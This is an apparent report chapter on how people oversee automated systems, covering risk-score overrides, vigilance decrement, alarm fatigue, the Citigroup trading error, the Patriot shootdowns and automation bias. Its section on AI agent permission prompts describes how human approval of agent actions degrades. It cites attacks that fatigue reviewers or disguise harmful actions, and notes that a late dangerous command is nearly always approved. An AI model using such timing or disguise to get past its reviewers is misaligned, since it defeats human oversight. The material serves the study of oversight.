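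Another limitation is that the fault did not affect cases at random. The families whose scores came out too low may have been at higher risk than other families with the same correct score, and workers may have been reacting to that extra risk rather than to a mismatch between the score and the records. Either way, workers were not just following the displayed score.

The workers had good evidence to use instead of the score. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which were still correct in the county's database because the error arose only when the tool retrieved them. Many workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the evidence and this experience helped, though they could not test it.

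Bail judges also had information that their algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. One likely reason the child welfare workers did better is that the software fault left important facts out of their scores. When the tool counted a long history with child services as zero, the worker could still see that history. A bail judge looking at a correctly calculated score would find such missing facts much less often.

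### Managers, merchants and monitors

Evidence from business also suggests that people override too often, though not everywhere. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that the hiring managers who overrode recommendations most often ended up with worse hires. Frequent overriding did not, however, distinguish bad bail judges from good ones.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool for managing stock. The overrides reduced profits overall but helped with products whose sales were still growing. This makes sense if the tool relies on past sales, which are a poor guide to future demand for those products. Fogliato and colleagues review other research that found a similar exception in pricing for business customers, where people could add value on quotes with unusual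 or complex features.

People would do better if they saved their overrides for cases like these, but they do not always recognise them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Such monitors are less useful than their average catch rate suggests, because the errors they miss tend to be the largest.

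### Doubting a good lie detector and trusting a bad marker

Experiments can show more directly what happens when people reject accurate advice, because the researchers control how accurate it is. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as operations and car accidents were truthful. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The researchers knew which statements were deceptive and set the verdicts to be right either 89% or 54% of the time.

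They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen true statement. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It is not the percentage of correct answers.

| Detector | Detector alone (AUC) | People using the detector (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Right 89% of the time | 0.90 | 0.76 |
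| Right 54% of the time | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the accurate detector would have done much better by copying it. With the poor detector, they did not reliably improve on it.

When the accurate detector rated a statement as deceptive, participants moved the rating an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but when it rated a statement as truthful, they moved the rating only about 3 points towards "deceptive". They changed confident accusations the most. This is partly arithmetic, since averaging an extreme rating with a moderate rating of one's own moves it a long way. But that does not explain why they treated equally confident ratings of truthfulness so differently.

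Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and worry about the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Participants who rated themselves better than the AI at detecting lies also tended to depart further from its verdicts, although earlier research has found that ordinary people detect lies no better than chance.

Reluctance to accuse does not necessarily lower the AUC, because shifting every rating equally towards "truthful" keeps the statements in the same order. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 suggests that people also ranked the statements less accurately, though part of the fall may come from participants using the scale differently from one another.

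Teachers in Greece made the opposite mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 of them a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, and teachers could work this out from a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had.

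Teachers were given a mark that was 3 points away from the fair one. When it was too harsh and labelled as a colleague's, their own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. When it was labelled as an AI's, that gap was 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Teachers under 51 and those confident with technology seemed especially likely to leave a harsh AI mark in place, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

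The teachers who saw the AI as more competent tended to correct its harsh mark less. Goulas and colleagues think harshness can look like a sign of competence. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

People resisted a harsh verdict from AI when it meant calling someone a liar, but accepted one more readily when it meant giving a student a low mark, so the two experiments do not support a general claim that people trust AI too much or too little. Whether teachers thought a mark came from AI or a colleague also mattered less than the difficulty of correcting a mark at all. Even when they had a checklist and thought a colleague had made the mistake, teachers on average removed only about half of the error in the harsh mark.

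### Aims that the score leaves out

Judges and caseworkers could object that these studies evaluate their decisions against the wrong goal, because a risk score predicts one outcome while the decision-maker may have several aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem. In sentencing, for example, judges also consider what punishment an offence deserves. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. If youth makes someone more likely to reoffend but also less to blame, a judge can accept the prediction and still have a good reason to depart from the recommendation.

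The objection applies much less to the bail study. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have had other priorities, and found similar results when they counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were also similar for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

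Those checks cannot rule out every other aim. For instance, a judge might have released a defendant despite the risk because the defendant had children to look after. But no legitimate aim explains why a judge would detain more people after an unrelated defendant's arrest.

In other settings, the organisation shares the aim that the system doesn't measure. Store managers who adjusted automatic stock orders sometimes improved results by taking into account the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the ordering system ignored. Adding the missing cost to the system may be a better solution, but the managers' overrides are useful until someone does.

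Equal treatment is another aim that a score may not measure, and overrides can help or harm it. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have sent 66% of cases involving Black children for investigation and 51% of other cases. The workers sent 62% and 53%, which narrowed the gap from 15 percentage points to 9. In Kentucky, Lee and colleagues report that judges were more likely to replace a recommended bail decision with a harsher one for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

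Some decisions have so many aims that nobody can say which overrides were right. In an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models that predicted admission, and randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers therefore protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, perhaps by weighing the score sensibly against everything else, or perhaps by paying it little attention.

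People may also have aims that their organisation would not want them to pursue, such as avoiding blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime, while one who releases someone against its advice takes the blame alone. A judge who wants to avoid blame may therefore follow a recommendation to detain despite good evidence that it is wrong.

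## Missed failures: long monitoring and too many alarms

A bail judge or a hotline worker knows that each case needs a decision, but someone monitoring an automated system often has to notice that a decision is needed. They can miss a fault because nothing has gone wrong for hours, or because so many warnings have been false that they no longer read them.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals on long patrols. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who published the main results in 1948, built a simplified version of the job. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in single steps for two hours and reported each time it made an occasional double step.

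Mackworth's participants missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate rose slowly, to 28% by the end. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback improved detection, and that amphetamines also improved it for a while.

Later researchers have seen the same decline in people monitoring computer networks for intrusions, supervising partly automated trains and overseeing industrial processes. They have been less sure of its cause. It may happen partly because people need to be more certain before they report a signal, and partly because they become less able to see one.

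Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had only one thing to do, people who oversee automation usually have other work, often because the automation was meant to free them for it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor a machine alongside other tasks. Participants did four half-hour sessions of a simplified flight task. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. When the automation failed to correct a gauge, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

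For some participants, the automation handled a constant share of the engine problems, either 88% or 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation detected about 33% of its failures, while those with variable automation detected about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, participants only monitored the gauges, with no joystick or fuel to manage. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people with several tasks had stopped looking at the gauges often enough, mainly when the automation's behaviour gave them no reason to keep checking.

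The automation missed at least one problem in eight, so it needed monitoring, and participants knew that catching its failures was part of their job. Paying less attention can be sensible when a machine is reliable, since watching the gauges takes time from the other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the later research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

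### Why people miss rare targets

In most real systems, failures are far rarer than in these experiments, and rarity causes misses even on a short task. Researchers study this by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and varying how many of the images contain one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that searchers can look at an image for as long as they like, so a miss cannot be due to looking away at the wrong moment, as it can in a test like Mackworth's, where the signal appears only briefly.

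People still miss many more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in North American breast screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened.

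This would happen even to a careful searcher, because the threshold that gives the fewest errors rises as targets become rarer. At that threshold, someone with a d′ of 3, which is very good, would miss about 7% of targets when half the images contain one and about 50% when only 1% do.

A difference in harm between the two errors can cancel this out. If missing a cancer is 99 times as harmful as recalling a healthy woman, the best threshold at 1% prevalence is the one that gives a 7% miss rate. A searcher who has drifted towards "nothing there" because that answer is nearly always right is then using the wrong threshold.

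Other explanations concern habit and attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes searchers who get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they have finished looking. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering. If they are right, urging people to report more doubtful cases would help less than the threshold theory implies, because people whose minds are wandering would not notice those cases.

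The effect is well established, whatever its cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites several experiments in which untrained people missed at least 40% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of trials or fewer. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have also found it in trained radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success. Enough studies now exist for a meta-analysis of how feedback shifts people's thresholds, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

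### Supervising a car that nearly always works

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 involved long monitoring, a rare hazard and a distracted supervisor. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. NTSB investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

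The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to emergencies, because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

The company relied on the safety driver to make up for this. The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, glanced down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

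They also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Supervisors could have checked for phone use in recordings from a camera pointed at the driver, but they rarely did. The driver was alone on a familiar route in a car that seldom required intervention, and had little reason to expect anyone to notice a lapse.

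Researchers led by Trent Victor at Volvo Cars showed in 2018 that keeping a driver's eyes on the road, as Uber needed to do, may not be enough. They ran three test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead almost perfectly. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large garbage bag, and the automation did not react.

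The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and that they had to supervise it. Some drivers also received reminders when they looked away or let go of the wheel, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

Those drivers saw the obstacle but did not realise in time that the car would do nothing about it. Because the car had driven excellently for half an hour, they expected it to brake or steer. To notice a machine's failure, a supervisor has to see the hazard and also recognise that the machine is not dealing with it. A camera that checks where the driver is looking can confirm only that the driver has seen the hazard.

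The study is a harsh test because the automation had been nearly faultless and then failed completely, but a supervised car on a public road would fail in much the same way. The drivers on the track also had more reason than most to expect that something might happen, because they knew they were in an experiment.

### Alarms that are mostly false

An alarm can alert a person who may not be looking. But most alarms for rare events are false, as the earlier example showed, and people learn to expect this.

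Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checking program flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A doctor who writes 10,000 prescriptions in a year will write ten dangerous ones, and the program will flag nine or ten of them. It will also flag about 500 of the 9,990 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be for dangerous prescriptions.

The doctor sees about two alerts each working day. The first 50 have a 39% chance of all being false, which means many doctors would go five weeks without seeing a true one. The alerts would seem worthless to them, although the program is catching nearly every dangerous prescription.

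In experiments by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most people came to respond to an alarm about as often as it had proved true. A doctor who responded to these alerts at that rate, without checking which looked serious, would act on about ten of the 509 in a year, and probably none of those ten would be for a dangerous prescription.

Making the program more sensitive can then reduce the number of dangerous prescriptions it prevents. If the doctor heeds 60% of true alerts, the program as described prevents about six dangerous prescriptions a year. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold so that the program flags 99% of dangerous prescriptions and 15% of safe ones. The doctor then sees three times as many alerts. If the extra alerts halve the share of true alerts the doctor heeds, the program prevents only about three dangerous prescriptions a year.

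A widely cited 2006 review of earlier research found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in practice. These rates don't show whether the doctors were wrong, because most of the alerts may have deserved to be dismissed.

In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reviewed patients' records to check whether prescribers were right to override alerts. Prescribers treating outpatients in a Boston hospital network had received 157,483 alerts and overridden 52.6% of them. In the sample the researchers checked, 53% of the overrides were appropriate. Correct overrides only slightly outnumbered wrong ones, so as a group the overrides did almost nothing to reduce the number of errors. Even if every accepted alert was correct, prescribers rejected about a third of all the correct alerts.

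The average combines types of alert with very different results. Reviewers judged 92% of overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of warnings about patients with weak kidneys, who may need a lower dose or a different drug. Prescribers overrode 77% of the allergy warnings and 78% of the kidney warnings. They would have done far better to keep dismissing the allergy warnings and start reading the kidney warnings. The similar rates suggest that they had learned to dismiss alerts in general, although the kidney warnings may also have been harder to act on.

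Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. In a later study of intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reviewers judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones were about six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be followed by actual or potential harm from the drug.

### The Citigroup trading error

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London dismissed hundreds of warnings at once and caused a brief, sharp fall in European share prices. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million and published detailed accounts of the incident.

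According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order for $444 billion.

The trader checked the size of the order in a field that was broken. The field should have multiplied the number of units by the price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, which the trader may have expected for a sale, this matched the intended order. Other fields on the same screen showed the order's true value.

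At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the warnings without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were *soft blocks*, and one button overrode them all. The soft block that should have warned about the total value displayed only a message that the figure was unavailable because market data was missing.

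The trader clicked the button. A final window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Safeguard | Who or what had to act | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | Software | $248 billion |
| List of 711 warnings | Trader | None beyond the hard blocks |
| Final confirmation | Trader | None |
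| Checks on entering the trading system | Software | $7 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | Software | $163 billion |
| Alerts to two monitoring teams | Staff | None |
| Separate display of the desk's risk | Trader | Everything still open at 9:10 |

The monitoring teams did no better than the trader. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. Its replacements, who usually watched clients' orders, did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They were busy answering clients' questions about why the market was falling. Software filtered out most of the alerts that a second team should have seen. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

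By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. One European share index had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 from a separate system that showed how much risk the desk was carrying, rather than from the 711 warnings. The trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing rapidly. That figure was independent evidence because it came from the trades themselves and did not depend on the missing price feed.

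Neither notice establishes that the trader had alert fatigue, because neither reports how often such lists appeared or how often their warnings were false. But the PRA criticises a design that let traders click through the alerts "with ease", and a warning about the whole order is hard to find among hundreds of minor ones. Accepting the final confirmation is harder to excuse, because it showed the correct total in a small window. The trader probably accepted it because the earlier check had already convinced them that the order was right.

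Both regulators put more weight on the lack of a hard block than on the trader's inattention. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of a basket since 2013, most recently to $4 billion, but the London desk had no such limit until the bank added one 11 days after the error.

### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI coding agent that asks permission for each step creates both problems. Dangerous requests are rare, like failures during long monitoring, and the prompts are frequent and nearly all harmless, like alerts from an alarm that is usually false.

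When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among Claude Code's prompts, its testers blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was visible in their text. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with that classifier, but the decline within sessions is what one would expect from Mackworth's results.

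Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who run Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Developers think they are more careful than Anthropic's test suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 48% said they read permission requests carefully. About 21% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there were so many requests that going through them was impossible. Most respondents (77%) said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That would be a good strategy if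 they can recognise such requests, but the test suggests that many people miss even an obvious one.

Some approval prompts do not contain enough information for the user to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script to see that code, however closely they read the prompt.

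People can do much better when prompts describe consequences in plain language and bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unneeded actions and about 6% of the needed ones.

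Those rates are close to the *h* of 60% and *f* of 5% used in the earlier worked examples. Here the reviewers cut the combined number of wrong actions and wrong refusals from 7 in 18 to about 3.5 in 18. By the break-even condition, though, the same people would add errors if fewer than about 9% of the assistant's actions went too far. A session of 18 prompts is too short to show much fatigue. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

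Showing fewer prompts did not make people more selective. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and so saw only about 11 prompts each, but they approved 67% of the unneeded actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18. The two groups did not see quite the same actions, because some participants' rules had already blocked or allowed certain ones. Still, the result suggests that the number of prompts may not be the whole problem.

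Reviewers may also approve finished work that contains a hidden fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that no automatic check caught. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

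Visible failures did restore some attention, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, programmers resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. This fits the 1993 finding that people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing.

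*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects did not rise over that period.

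Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. But the agents were updated during the seven-month study, and reviewers would also approve better code more often and comment on it less. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not separate the two explanations. Even at the end, reviewers were approving well under half of the submissions, whereas Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. People seem to keep more of their judgment when they review finished work that they may reject than when they answer prompts that interrupt them every few seconds.

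Attackers can also cause fatigue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. An attacker who can influence an agent's requests can also influence their timing. Based on Anthropic's figures, a dangerous command that arrives after 50 harmless ones has about a 95% chance of being approved.

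## Accepting wrong advice from a machine

A person who notices a machine's output may still accept it when it is wrong. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of omission*, the person does nothing because the machine failed to report a problem. In an *error of commission*, the person follows a wrong instruction or verdict from the machine, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. In the car example, a driver who carries on towards an obstacle because no chime sounded makes an error of omission, and a driver who brakes on a clear road because a chime sounded makes an error of commission.

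Errors of omission are mostly failures to notice, like those of people who monitor a machine for hours. Errors of commission are harder to explain, because the machine's advice has drawn the person's attention to something specific that they could check.

### A simulated flight with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced each event and said what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges and map were always right.

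Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this line of research, gives fuller results:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| No response to the six events the aid missed | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct on the 88 events the aid got right | 94% | 82% |
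| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7% | 83.7% |

The students without the aid show that the six missed events were easy to see. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one.

Even so, the aid improved the overall score by five points, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. The students added very little to it. The aid alone would have been right on 88 events, and the students using it were right on 88.7. They corrected between five and six of its 12 errors and went wrong on about five of its 88 correct prompts. That gives a catch rate of 47% and a false-override rate of about 6%, barely enough to pass the break-even condition. (Some of those five mistakes were probably slips rather than decisions to reject a prompt.)

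Airline pilots can make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs that could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots relied on the message and shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

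### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a radar-guided missile system, twice accepted the system's wrong classification of a friendly aircraft and shot it down, killing three airmen in total.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad, to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

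The operators had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. The British board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

The battery crew probably did not ignore any evidence. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Unlike the students in the 1999 experiment, who could check perfect gauges, the battery crew had almost nothing to contradict the screen. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense"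 and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile and thought the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

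Agreement between the batteries was not strong evidence, because their errors were not independent. Both had the same software weakness, so they could easily make the same mistake. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify targets. The Army had not included this knowledge in the crews' training or procedures.

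The crews also had little reason to expect a missile on any given track. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. It described Patriot's largely automatic operating method as suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

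American crews fired at 11 targets, two of which were friendly. These figures don't show how often crews caught the system's errors, because they leave out any false classifications that crews rejected. Hawley attributes the shootdowns to automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had trained them to do. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had deteriorated.

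### Planted errors in medicine

Medical researchers can plant wrong advice among real cases and count how many doctors accept it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

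| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the published rates to the AI's 28 right and 12 wrong ratings. Copying the AI every time would have got 70% of the ratings right. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of its wrong ratings but also changed about 20% of its right ones to wrong ones, so there is no evidence that they could tell the two apart. Only the very experienced group did slightly better than copying.

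The drop from about 80% to 20% reflects both the harm done by wrong ratings and the help given by correct ones, because all the radiologists had advice on every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was high.

A trial with a language model needs the same care. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomly assigned doctors trained in AI to receive either error-free advice or advice that included errors, and let them choose whether to consult it. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, names the model as ChatGPT-4o. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included errors scored 14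 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the top-choice diagnosis.

AI-Rx calls this a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had AI. The trial measured how much the AI's errors worsened the performance of doctors who were free to ignore them. We can't conclude from it that the doctors would have done better without the model, since good advice on the other cases may have helped them.

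In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI becomes less accurate. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. As a further clue, the sound wave shown on the screen for each of the last ten came from a different recording.

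The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than doctors judging the same sounds unaided. Every correct answer in the last block was an override, so the catch rate there was 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that answering first protected people from wrong advice. The accuracy of this group's first answers did not clearly change from block to block, so its members were abandoning correct answers after seeing wrong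 advice.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. Trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

These doctors never learned which of their answers were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, that did give feedback. For each of 60 imaginary patients, participants decided whether to give a new drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

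| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked: share treated | 89% | 56% | Same for both groups |
| Drug that worked: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | Same for both groups |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without treatment. The doctors could have found these rates by counting recoveries, but on average they still rated the drug more effective for patients with the favourable label.

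The AI's labels account for only part of this mistake. The doctors also rated the useless drug at 47 for patients the AI had labelled less sensitive. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to credit a treatment when many patients recover. Neither experiment had a group without labels, so they don't show how large the mistake would have been without the AI.

### Why people defer

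Researchers have suggested that people follow wrong advice because checking takes effort, because they have learned to trust a machine that is usually right, or because they feel the machine shares the responsibility. All three explanations may be true, and experiments have only partly separated them.

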